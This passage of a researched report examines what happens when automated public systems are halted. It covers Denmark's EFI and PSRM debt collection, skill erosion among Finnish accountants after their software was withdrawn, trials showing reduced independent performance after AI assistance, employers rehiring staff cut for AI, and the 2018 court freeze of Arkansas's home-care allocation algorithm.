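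### Debt grows while PSRM replaces EFI

The replacement for EFI is PSRM (Public Sector Revenue Management). Parliament's finance committee approved it in September 2016, and the last of its basic functions went into use in June 2020. Development cost DKK 1.3 billion, less than 1 per cent over the final budget, according to Skatteministeriet's *Aktstykke nr. 224* (2021). The ministry stated that by then PSRM lawfully and automatically handled the types of collection that bring in the most money.

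However, the ministry had not finished moving claims out of DMI and had to run both systems. In 2015 the government had wanted to stop using DMI as well as EFI, but DMI still held debts in June 2025. Gældsstyrelsen's *Mit gældsoverblik* (2025) records that debtors could first see those debts online that month.

Unpaid debt grew by more than 40 per cent between 2015 and 2020 and then levelled off. Rigsrevisionen's *Revisionen af statens forvaltning i 2025* (2026) gives the following amounts, from which the percentages are calculated. The amounts are in 2025 prices and are not comparable with the ministry's 2015 figures.

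| Year | Debt at year end (DKK billion) | Collected in the year (DKK billion) | Collected as a share of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 108.8 | 8.1 | 7.4% |
| 2015 | 124.5 | 8.3 | 6.7% |
| 2016 | 144.9 | 7.5 | 5.2% |
| 2017 | 151.5 | 9.4 | 6.2% |
| 2018 | 161.0 | 9.7 | 6.0% |
| 2019 | 170.8 | 11.5 | 6.7% |
| 2020 | 179.0 | 13.6 | 7.6% |
| 2023 | 188.0 | 15.3 | 8.1% |
| 2025 | 177.1 | 15.1 | 8.5% |

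Collection has recovered, and the state now collects a larger share of the debt than it did under EFI. But at the end of 2025 the ministry still could not pursue DKK 20.1 billion, or 11 per cent of all the debt, because nobody had supplied the information needed to show that collecting it would be lawful.

Rigsrevisionen (2025) reported that in 2024 the ministry sent the debt agency DKK 5.8 billion of newly created business debt, even though it was uncertain whether the agency could lawfully collect it. A good collection system does not help much if the systems that feed it continue to send doubtful claims. The agency also could not recover some claims through wage deductions because its software did not support this, according to Gældsstyrelsen's *Årsrapport 2023* (2024).

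The ministry expects to recover only DKK 41.3 billion of the DKK 156.9 billion owed to the state itself at the end of 2025, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Revisionen af statsregnskabet for 2025* (2026). The other DKK 115.6 billion includes debts that may have expired and debts of people who have no money, but the auditors do not give separate figures for the two. Write-offs have become a large part of Gældsstyrelsen's work. The agency set a target of removing DKK 29.1 billion of debt in 2025 through collection and write-offs combined. It collected DKK 15.1 billion, so it would have needed to write off about DKK 14 billion to meet the target.

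### Could Denmark have avoided the halt?

The legal case for stopping payment plans and wage deductions was very strong because the plans were in principle invalid and both measures relied on calculations of ability to pay that broke the rules. Once SKAT had been advised of this, continuing would have meant knowingly taking money unlawfully.

The case for suspending all automated collection is weaker. Kammeradvokaten examined only some functions and cautioned that its findings did not necessarily apply to the rest. SKAT could perhaps have continued to set debts off against tax refunds, using only the 3.6 million claims found enforceable. However, it would have needed to be confident that the software did nothing else to those claims, and it did not fully understand what the software did, so a complete halt was a reasonable choice.

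Critics thought the shutdown let debtors off. DKNYT's *Kommuner vil overtage SKATs gældsopkrævning* reported that tens of thousands of people escaped payment, at least for a time. The mayor of Helsingør, Benedikte Kiær, called this a bad signal to send to citizens.

The halt cost money, but probably much less than the growth in debt. If SKAT had continued to collect 7.4 per cent of the debt each year, as in 2014, it would have brought in about DKK 8.7 billion more between 2016 and 2019. Debt grew by DKK 46.3 billion over those four years, so the shortfall explains less than a fifth of the growth. This is a rough estimate, which may be too high because some of the extra money would have been collected unlawfully and some arrived later, or too low because EFI's problems were already holding back collection in 2014.

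Other losses came from the faults and would have arisen even without a halt. They include the claims that expired before September 2015, the repayments, and most of the work of checking old files. They also include the cost of PSRM if Accenture was right that EFI was beyond repair. Some debts could not have been recovered by any system. In June 2015, before the halt, the ministry classed DKK 51.9 billion of the DKK 71.9 billion outstanding as uncollectable. Lauritzen told parliament that nobody could isolate EFI's effect on the total, although he said its launch had clearly affected both the amount of debt and the quality of the data.

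Halting the software earlier would probably have cost less. By December 2014 SKAT knew that many expiry dates were wrong, and the auditors had said so publicly. SKAT still let the software run for another nine months, and staff later had to review the payments from that period.

Kiær wanted municipalities to resume collecting the debts owed to them, since they had done so more effectively before. They might well have done so again for new debts, which had recent paperwork. But municipal claims made up less than 5 per cent of the total in June 2015, so returning them would have left SKAT with nearly all of the problem.

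## Staff who can no longer do the work by hand (2015 to 2026)

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm withdrew the software that handled its clients' fixed assets (long-term property such as buildings and machinery). Unlike Denmark's caseworkers, who had been held back by bad data, the firm still had usable records. It also had experienced accountants, but after years of relying on the software they could no longer do the work properly without it.

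### The firm finds out what its software had been doing

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years a company uses it. In Finland a company can depreciate an asset by one amount in its accounts and by another for tax, and its accountant has to track the difference from year to year. If nobody does this, the accounts and the tax reports stop matching, and the error becomes hard to trace.

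Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied the firm, which they call AccComp, in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). Its software calculated depreciation for both purposes, filled in the tax form, and drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Managers withdrew it because they wanted one accounting system for the whole company. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use Excel.

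The researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and April 2017. Two worked for the software's supplier, and only three people had used both the old system and its replacement. The findings about lost skill therefore rest mainly on what three people remembered. Nobody had tested their skills before they started using the software or after they stopped.

Those three people say that when the firm was choosing its new system, the accountants could not list the features they needed because they did not know everything the old one did. Someone left out the function that allocated depreciation differences to each asset, which one accountant remembered as a "luxury feature", although the law requires the allocation. Nobody did the allocations by hand either, because nobody knew they were necessary.

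Accounts differ on how long this lasted. One accountant said they noticed after a year, while the researchers also write that the allocations had been missing for two years. A follow-up paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), reports that clients and the tax office began asking about mismatched balance sheets some months after the change.

This kind of failure is hard to spot because it doesn't necessarily create a backlog. The accountants were producing reports, but the reports were wrong. An agency that judges its manual fallback only by the number of cases waiting could miss similar errors.

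One of the three had never learned the skill, because she had not done this work before the software arrived. She told the researchers that people don't really get to the bottom of a task "when you already have it automated". Refresher training won't be enough for staff like her.

### Two years of relearning

The accountants first tried to reverse-engineer the software's rules from its completed tax forms, which they copied into Excel. They could still open the old program offline, so they also compared their own calculations with its records for long-standing clients. This helped with fairly simple cases.

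The accountants also read the tax rules and the software's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, which it now made compulsory. The accountants wrote their own manuals as they learned.

AccComp paid the old software's supplier to handle the hardest cases. The supplier's consultants traced the missing allocations and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

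By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. In the meantime, an accountant who had mostly done general accounting was spending most of her time on fixed assets. The team leader called the period "really excruciating" but thought it was good for people to understand the work again.

AccComp was able to recover this way because it could still open the old program, its supplier was willing to help, and the consultants could correct the reports afterwards. A payroll office would not have two years to relearn the job.

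### How reliance leads to skill erosion

For the 2023 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues extended the study to 25 interviews, the last of them in September 2020. The sample still included only four people who had experienced skill erosion themselves. From their accounts the researchers built a causal model, which works as follows:

1. The task is slow and difficult. Accountants can make it easier by practising until they are good at it, which takes a long time, or by giving it to the software, which helps immediately.
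2. The software works well. Errors disappear and the tax office asks fewer questions, so the accountants stop worrying about whether they understand the task.
3. They pay less attention to the steps the software performs. They also make less effort to keep up with the law, and they stop checking the results.
4. They gradually forget what they knew, and they do not learn new rules as the law changes.
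5. The task is now harder for them to do by hand than it was at the start, so they have more reason to rely on the software, and the cycle repeats.

Each loss in step 3 makes accountants rely more on the software. An accountant who no longer knows the steps can't do them without the software. One who hasn't followed changes in the law needs the software to apply them, and one who can't judge a result has no grounds for doubting it. One accountant at AccComp copied and pasted the software's suggested replies to the tax office without thinking much about them. Another stopped listening in training sessions because the supplier would update the software anyway.

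Managers go through a similar cycle. The software saves time and the firm does better, so they see no reason to insist on training. AccComp had foreseen part of the problem. It appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, but it neither required the others to attend such courses nor tested what they knew. That accountant disliked the decision to withdraw the software and left soon afterwards.

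In this model, reliable software is worse for skills than software that sometimes fails, because staff never have to step in. The researchers also suggest that explanations can add to the loss of skill. AccComp's accountants could press a key to see how the software had reached a figure. They rarely did, but having the option made them comfortable relying on the software.

The model is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers built it from the same interviews that it explains, and other accountants recognising it is only weak confirmation. The model also does not predict how quickly people lose a skill. A simpler explanation for the missing allocations is that AccComp replaced its software without listing what the old system did, so even a skilled accountant might have assumed that the new one performed the step too. Skill erosion better explains why the accountants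 struggled for so long once they knew about the problem.

### What people can do after AI help ends

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials that measured what the Finnish study could not. The trials included 1,222 people recruited online. Some could ask an AI assistant for help with a series of problems, and the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

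| Trial | People analysed | Solved: had used AI / worked alone | Skipped: had used AI / worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers, so weak participants stayed in the AI group but were excluded from the other. The second trial screened people before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 0.20 standard deviations, which is small. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the reading trial, the gap in correct answers was 0.42 standard deviations.

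How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second trial, those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Other results are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The review also describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without help. Those who had previously had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of that gain remained a week later. The people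 who gained had mainly used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of a task closer to checking a benefits claim. Over several weeks, people judged whether claims were true, with AI help for part of each session. They were more accurate with the help. Their accuracy before receiving it did not detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new claims just after using it declined.

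All of these trials concern people who were learning or doing short tasks. The best-known evidence on experienced workers is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that other measures of their performance did not fall significantly. The drop could be real skill loss, but the study can't establish that.

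### How far this applies to case handling

The trials closest to case handling measured staff while they had an AI tool, so they do not show how the same staff would perform if it stopped. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a tool for reviewing court rulings against people who did not respond to a debt claim. Reviewers with the tool were faster and more accurate. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbots were right. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customer service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, dealt with customers faster and received better ratings when they had an AI assistant.

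Results achieved with AI can mislead managers about how well staff would work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's scores while using AI overstated how well they did later without it. People who never asked for help did slightly better later than their earlier scores suggested. An agency that plans its manual fallback from current productivity figures would also overestimate what its staff can do by hand, on a larger scale.

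The learning trials are most relevant to staff who joined after the software arrived. They suggest that people who only accept its answers will learn less than people who work out the case themselves, which fits the AccComp accountant who never learned the task. The Finnish case is still the best evidence on long-serving staff, despite its tiny sample. Caseworkers may use software for years, but Liu and colleagues' participants used it for 10 to 15 minutes and took the test straight away, so nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades. The participants also had no financial reason to get the answers right, and they could skip problems, whereas caseworkers shouldn't skip claimants.

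Effects of the size found in these experiments would not make a manual fallback unworkable. In the logic puzzle experiment, people who had used AI later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not, a rate 11 per cent slower. Participants chose whether to use AI, so AI use may not have caused the gap. If staff slowed down by that much in the earlier example of an agency receiving 1,000 cases a day, manual capacity would fall from 300 decisions a day to about 266. The backlog after 20 working days would rise from 14,000 to about 14,700, and it would take 73 days to clear instead of 70.

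In case handling, forgetting a whole step would do far more damage than working a little slower. Staff who don't know that a step exists will omit it in every case that needs it, and working faster only produces more wrong decisions. If they realise that they don't know how to decide a case and stop, manual capacity falls to zero and the backlog reaches 20,000 cases.

### Employers who cut staff and hired again

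An organization can't rely on skilled staff to take over the work by hand if they have left. The clearest public example is Canada, which dismissed pay advisers before the Phoenix pay system was ready. Some companies have since reversed cuts they made because of AI.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service roles after introducing an AI voice bot, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and staff were working overtime to answer them. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* puts the number of staff at more than 40.

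The bank conceded in its statement that it still needed the 45 roles. Some reports said it had conceded that the bot failed, but the statement does not include that. The bank reversed its decision within eight weeks, before people had much time to forget the work or settle into other jobs. An agency that discovers its mistake after seven years won't be able to call the same people back as easily.

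Other well-known cases are less clear examples of rehiring:

- Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive acknowledged that the company had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. It still uses AI for routine enquiries.
- Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years after AI quality checks disappointed it. Some had worked for Ford before, but the company has not said that it dismissed them all because of AI.
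- IBM has an assistant that resolves 94 per cent of routine HR queries, while people handle the other 6 per cent. It plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly because its HR chief expects a shortage of experienced staff within a few years if it does not.

IBM's reasoning is relevant to any manual fallback. The people who handle the hardest 6 per cent of the work probably learned by doing the other 94 per cent, and their successors will need another way to learn.

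The surveys on rehiring are difficult to interpret. Robert Half, a staffing firm that benefits when companies hire, surveyed about 2,000 American hiring managers, and two IBTimes UK articles report the result differently. One says that 32 per cent of those who had cut a job because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one. The other applies the 32 per cent to everyone surveyed, which would make rehiring much more common. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* gives 29 per cent overall and 35 per cent for HR roles. It also cites a Gartner survey from October 2025 in which 20 per cent of 321 customer service leaders had reduced their headcount while adopting AI. If that is typical, most employers, at least in customer service, have not yet made cuts that would need reversing.

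Among managers who had rehired staff, 40 per cent cited knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, and 38 per cent had needed more human checking than they expected. People who have that knowledge or can do that checking are hard to hire quickly from outside. If the example agency has no spare staff and recruitment takes 12 weeks, its backlog will grow by 60,000 cases before the first new caseworker arrives. Rehiring can correct a staffing mistake over months, but it is too slow to provide a manual fallback when a system is halted at short notice.

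### Keeping staff able to do the work

AccComp's experience suggests several remedies, and two members of the research team proposed others in an interview with Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*. The proposals include training environments without automation, regular workshops on unusual cases, and audits in which staff must justify the software's results. Nobody has tested whether these preserve the ability to decide real cases, so the support for each is mostly reasoning.

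**Regular manual cases** are the most direct form of practice. Suppose the example agency has 50 caseworkers who can each decide six cases a day by hand. If each decides one case a week without the software, this takes about 3 per cent of their time, or fewer than two full-time posts. They should decide the case before they see the software's answer; otherwise they are likely to agree with it.

The comparison also tests the software. If a fault affects one case in 20, a random sample of 50 cases has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one affected case. Staff will notice the fault only if they know the correct answer, so an experienced colleague needs to look into every disagreement. An agency that relies on agreement alone would miss any mistake that the staff and the software both made.

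**Rotation** means moving people between ordinary work and the tasks that software usually does. It prevents one person from becoming the only one who understands a process, as happened at AccComp, but people work more slowly for a while after each move. AccComp adopted a version of rotation after its difficulties. It expected the whole team to know how to do the work and the team leader to help only when the others could not manage.

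Drills test the whole manual fallback. Staff spend half a day deciding copies of closed cases with the software off, and someone compares their decisions with the correct ones. A drill can reveal that nobody can open the records or that the instructions are out of date, which a caseworker practising alone at a working computer may never discover. Two half-day drills a year for 50 people take 50 working days, roughly a quarter of one full-time employee's working year. The agency should include new joiners and some cases that arose after the latest change in the law, since mistakes are most likely there.

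**Written process descriptions** take little effort to keep but are easy to ignore. AccComp's accountants lost the skill despite a clear manual and explanations built into the software, though the manual helped them relearn it. A good description lists every step the software performs, including those no user requests, and gives the rule behind each step and a worked example. Whoever changes the code should have to update the description at the same time. If AccComp's managers had had such a list in 2015, they would probably have recognised the "luxury feature" as a legal requirement.

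Software design may help too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse afterwards than students without it. A version that guided students through the problems largely avoided this harm. The same paper cites Buçinca and colleagues (2025), who found that people did better on their own after seeing explanations that contrasted two options than after seeing ones that covered a single option. A benefits system could similarly have caseworkers enter a provisional decision before it shows its own. This would slow down every case, so it makes most sense for difficult ones.

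### Is it wasteful to preserve a skill nobody uses?

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who studied AccComp, questioned in 2018 whether manual skills are worth keeping if work is becoming more automated anyway. In 2023 they noted that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning a useful one. AccComp's manager said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that "automation is the way to go". The firm had seven years of savings, or more than ten according to the 2018 paper, before it had to relearn the task. Neither paper gives a figure for the savings or the cost of relearning, so AccComp may well have saved more than it spent.

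A rough calculation supports the critics more than one might expect. If the example agency's 50 caseworkers each decide one case a week by hand for 44 weeks a year, they will decide 44,000 cases this way over 20 years. If the agency has a single 20-day halt in that time, keeping the skill lets them decide 6,000 cases during it. Measured only in cases, the practice takes about seven times as much manual work as it makes possible during the halt.

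But a count of cases doesn't account for urgency, and the 6,000 could be the most urgent ones. The calculation also leaves out the faults that staff discover by deciding cases manually, and finding them may prevent a halt or shorten it. Staff who check the software's decisions also need to know how to decide a case, whether or not a halt happens. AccComp's accountants needed that skill even while the software was working perfectly, because they were legally responsible for reports that they could no longer assess.

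Penttinen told Athow that it is hard to decide which skills to keep, because a skill that seems redundant now may be needed later. A reasonable test is to keep a skill if people would suffer serious harm before staff could relearn it. Payroll and first payments of income support clearly pass this test. For tasks that fail it, such as automated dismissals, an up-to-date process description and a contract for outside help may be enough, although whoever reviews a dismissal still has to understand it.

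## A court order leaves Arkansas with no approved way to award care (2018)

On 14 May 2018 a judge barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using an algorithm to decide how much home care disabled people received. The department said it had no legal authority to let its nurses decide instead, and for almost five months it awarded no hours to anyone new. It had looked better prepared for manual work than the Finnish accountants, because its nurses had set these hours themselves until the end of 2015 and still visited the same people to collect the data.

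### How the algorithm set hours of care

Arkansas pays for aides to help people wash, dress and eat at home if they are disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. The federal government covers about 70 per cent of the cost through a Medicaid "waiver", which relaxes some of its usual rules for the state.

A nurse used to visit each applicant, ask about 30 questions and decide the weekly hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from an organisation that represents people on low incomes. In 2013 the department introduced a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still decided. In January 2016 the state merged its programmes for older and younger adults into one called ARChoices and began to use an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). It worked like this:

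1. A nurse visited and filled in the long questionnaire.
2. Software used the answers and the person's diagnoses to place them in one of 23 groups.
3. Each group had a fixed number of weekly hours, which the nurse could not change.

According to Legal Aid, the department admitted in court papers that it had lost the data it used to set those hours. Senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.

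According to Legal Aid figures in *Judge*, Davis's report for the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 47 per cent of the people assessed by May 2016 lost hours, 43 per cent gained hours and 10 per cent saw no change. Legal Aid put the number who lost hours at about 4,000. The department had no figures for the size of the cuts, but people with the greatest needs seem to have lost most. The old programmes had allowed up to 48 or 56 hours a week. By November 2016, one person had qualified for the new maximum of 81 hours and 158 people had 46, while everyone else assessed had 37 or fewer.

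Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and ate through a feeding tube. The algorithm cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). In Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the seven people who later sued in state court said their care had been cut by an average of 43 per cent.

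Appeals rarely helped. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that one legislator had seen figures showing that 281 people appealed over two years and nine succeeded. Thomas Nichols, a lawyer for the advocacy group Disability Rights Arkansas, said a person could win only by showing that the notice was inadequate or that a nurse had recorded an answer wrongly. Evidence from doctors that someone needed more hours made no difference.

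### The ruling and the emergency rule

Legal Aid won in court because of how the department had announced the change, not because the courts found the algorithm itself unfair. In Jacobs's federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a U.S. District Court judge ruled in 2016 that the department had not properly notified her, but he rejected her claim that it lacked ascertainable standards for awarding care.

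The state case began on 26 January 2017 and concerned public notice. Judge Wendell Griffen first issued a temporary order that protected only the seven plaintiffs. In May 2018 he ruled that the department had broken the state's rule-making law. The department's 2015 notice had not mentioned the new way of allocating hours, and a letter had told participants they would receive "the same services", as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. Griffen barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had "properly promulgated" the rule, which normally means giving at least 30 days' notice and taking public comments.

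Arkansas law also allows emergency rules, which need no public notice and last up to 120 days. Three days after the ruling, the department took an emergency rule containing the same algorithm to a panel of legislators, who approved it, and the rule took effect on 18 May. Griffen suspended it on 21 May and two days later found the department in contempt of court, calling the rule "an emergency only because the agency chose to call it that". In June he ordered the department to publish the number of people it had failed to reassess. He also referred two of its lawyers and a deputy director, Mark White, to a professional conduct committee.

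The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two in April 2019, in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*. Justice Shawn Womack reasoned that a court can punish a party only for breaking an express command. Griffen had required a properly promulgated rule, and the department had followed the legal procedure for emergency rules. If Griffen had wanted to prohibit that procedure, Womack reasoned, he needed to do so explicitly in the order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp disagreed, because the official who signed the justification for the emergency had testified that she knew of no facts to support it. The court did not decide whether Griffen had been right to suspend the emergency rule, since a permanent one had already replaced it.

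### Could nurses have decided the hours again?

With the emergency rule suspended, the department said it could not enrol new people in ARChoices or carry out annual reassessments of the 8,800 already in it. Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, who later co-wrote the oversight guide *Rethinking the Loop*, replied that nurses could use their judgement as they had before 2016.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services answered that CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, had approved the ARChoices waiver on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. It said the two older waivers had expired when ARChoices began. If that was correct, even nurses who remembered the job well no longer had the authority they had used in 2015.

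For a month nobody had established whether it was correct. At the hearing on 23 May, White testified that he did not know of any request to CMS to use a different method, or of any explicit wording that prevented a nurse from allocating hours. The department then asked CMS. On 12 June a CMS official, George Failla, replied by email that CMS had not approved an alternative and "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", and that the state therefore could not let nurses decide. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quotes the email.

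De Liban objected that Failla was answering a "very short and slanted" letter and might not have known all the facts. He argued that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that from 2013 to 2015 the state had combined an electronic questionnaire with nurses' discretion. In July, Legal Aid filed a second lawsuit to force the department to go back to that method.

De Liban may have been right about the regulations, but CMS decides whether a state has complied with its waiver and can withhold money if it has not. Ignoring Failla's email would have put the programme's federal funding at risk. So from 12 June nurses' discretion was not a safe option, which the department had only assumed before then. Failla also ruled out less than the department implied. He rejected unstructured judgement but did not write that CMS would refuse every method other than RUGs.

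### The backlog

The department released several counts of waiting cases. The counts in the table come from the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, except the figures for 25 June, which come from *Judge Griffen rips Human Services for refusing to use nurses to assess* (2018), a news report that the campaign group NASGA reposted.

| Date in 2018 | New cases waiting | Description | Existing recipients waiting | Description |
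|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 870 | Applications not processed | 1,360 | Due for annual assessment |
| 25 June | 1,116 | People waiting for services | 1,377 | Reassessments of current recipients |
| 31 August | 1,869 | New enrollees without hours | 2,411 | Overdue for reassessment |
| 8 October | Almost 2,400 | Applications | More than 2,800 | Overdue for reassessment |

Descriptions of the new cases vary, which could matter because some applicants do not qualify and never become enrollees. However, Associated Press (2018) described the 25 June count as unprocessed applications, so the department was probably counting one queue throughout. If so, the queue grew by about 13 people a day from 11 June to 8 October. Because nobody could award hours by hand, every new application added to the backlog.

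At 13 a day, only about 360 applications would have accumulated between the ruling and 11 June. The other 500 or so were presumably already in progress when Griffen ruled. Dividing the 870 by the 28 days since the ruling gives 31 a day, which therefore overstates the rate of new applications.

The reassessment figures are less reliable. The count rose by 17 in two weeks and then by more than 1,000 in the next ten weeks, which suggests the department changed what it was counting. A person "due" for an assessment is not necessarily overdue. Only the last two counts clearly measure the same thing, and they show a rise of a little over 10 a day. If 8,800 annual reassessments were spread evenly over the year, about 24 would fall due each day, but some people will have died or left the programme, and the dates may have been bunched.

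By October the two queues held about 5,200 people. To clear them before a new method began on 1 January, staff would have had to finish about 62 cases a day on top of the roughly 37 that normally arrived.

### Recipients keep their hours, and applicants get none

The freeze protected many people who already had care, because the department could not cut their hours further without a reassessment. An official testified that the department would not lose federal funding for current recipients, although in June White was still waiting for CMS to confirm that people with overdue assessments could keep receiving services.

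But the order did not undo earlier cuts. Someone whose hours were cut from 46 to 35 in 2016 had no new assessment to restore them, and someone whose health had worsened since their last assessment could not get a new one to justify more hours.

New applicants received no care from the programme while they waited. White told legislators in September that in "several instances" people waiting for care hours had gone into institutions, which the programme exists to prevent. De Liban knew of two people who had entered institutions because the algorithm had reduced their care. Neither account is a full count, so it is not possible to tell whether the algorithm or the halt put more people into institutions, but both clearly did harm.

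Luke Mattingly, who ran a care organisation for older people, agreed the algorithm's cuts were wrong but thought the freeze was hurting applicants. "If you have zero hours right now, 30 hours still goes a long way," he told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

None of the seven people who sued was a new applicant. In February 2018 Disability Rights Arkansas asked to join the case with three more recipients, pointing out that any ruling would affect everyone in the programme. Both Legal Aid and the department opposed the request because it would delay a judgment. Griffen refused it in April, partly because he thought it too early to challenge changes that might follow from the case (Davis, 2018, *Group's request in Medicaid suit tossed by Arkansas judge*).

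The freeze also helped bring the algorithm back. In September two legislative committees recommended against the permanent rule after hearing from people who had lost care. One member, Josh Miller, who was in the programme and had lost hours himself, said he did not want to hold up other people's services but did not want those people assessed with RUGs either. Five days later another panel allowed the rule to proceed, though its chairman, Kim Hammer, noted that RUGs was not the system legislators wanted. By then more than 1,800 people were waiting, and the department had offered no other way to serve them.

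### Who was responsible for the freeze?

Griffen's order was broader than needed to protect the people who sued. He could have barred the department from reducing anyone's hours while letting it use RUGs for new applicants for a few months. That would have been legally awkward, since he had found the whole rule invalid, but courts sometimes delay the effect of such a ruling to avoid disruption. He also suspended the emergency rule, which would otherwise have lasted until about 15 September, close to when the department expected its permanent rule to take effect. The supreme court's later reasoning supports the department on this point, though allowing the emergency rule would have exposed existing recipients to cuts in the meantime.

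CMS shares some of the responsibility. Failla refused one substitute and did not offer another, although applicants were already waiting. When CMS found problems with states' Medicaid renewal software in 2023, it told them to adopt an approved stopgap. Offering Arkansas a similar stopgap in June 2018 could have shortened the wait.

Still, the department had the most time to prevent the freeze and the clearest warnings. In February 2017, Griffen had already criticised its efforts to publicise the change, according to the Associated Press's *Judge bans Arkansas from changing some services for disabled* (2017). The supreme court unanimously upheld his temporary order that November. In March 2018 the department itself argued that invalidating the rules would end all ARChoices services, as Davis reported in *Advocates in Arkansas at odds over Medicaid suit*. That outcome would have been worse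 than the freeze, yet two months later the department had no substitute ready and no evidence that it had asked CMS for one.

The department had nearly 16 months between the start of the lawsuit and the ruling. In that time it could have taken several precautions without conceding the case:

- **Adopt the rule again with proper notice.** In May 2018 the department expected this to take about four months. Had it begun by the end of 2017, it would probably have had a valid rule before Griffen ruled. De Liban suggested this option in March 2018, but by then it was too late to finish by May.
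- **Ask CMS what it would accept.** Failla's answer came within a month of the ruling. With the same answer a year earlier, the department could have designed a structured method that CMS might approve.
- **Prepare a temporary award for new applicants.** An emergency rule giving each person a provisional number of hours, without RUGs, would not have broken Griffen's order.

The third precaution might have required state money if CMS refused to contribute. The department estimated that waiver services cost about $8,500 a person each year, according to Legal Aid's fact sheet. If the queue grew steadily from 500 to 2,400 over the 147 days from the ruling to 8 October, and everyone in it qualified, provisional care at that average would have cost about $5 million. Any other Medicaid cover that applicants needed would have cost extra. Nursing-home care would have cost much more, about $47,600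 a person each year, although most people in the queue would not have gone into a home.

A department defending its rule in court may worry that adopting it again would look like admitting fault. Proper notice would also have invited the opposition that appeared in 2018. These are understandable reasons for delay, but they do not justify leaving applicants with no care when the department had foreseen the problem.

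The department lost more time after the ruling. It had planned a public hearing on the permanent rule for 12 June but abandoned the process because of Griffen's remarks at the contempt hearing, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). By 11 June it was asking Griffen whether it could restart the process. It held five hearings in July, and Griffen lifted his order on 8 October, once the new rule was in place.

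### The 2019 method

RUGs returned for less than three months. From 1 January 2019, the department instead estimated how many minutes of help each person needed with tasks such as dressing, eating and bathing, and calculated their hours of care from that estimate. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *In-home care changes OK'd by lawmakers* describes annual limits of $30,000 for people with the greatest needs, $20,000 for a middle group and $5,000 for the rest. People already receiving care worth more than $30,000 could keep all of it in 2019 and 95 per cent of it in 2020. Anyone could request a temporary increase in exceptional circumstances, such as the death of a carer.

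The Arkansas Secretary of State's *Arkansas Administrative Rules* lists dates of 5 October and 21 December 2018 for the new standards, which suggests the formal process took about 11 weeks. Designing the method took longer, but the two steps together would probably have fitted into the 16 months of litigation.

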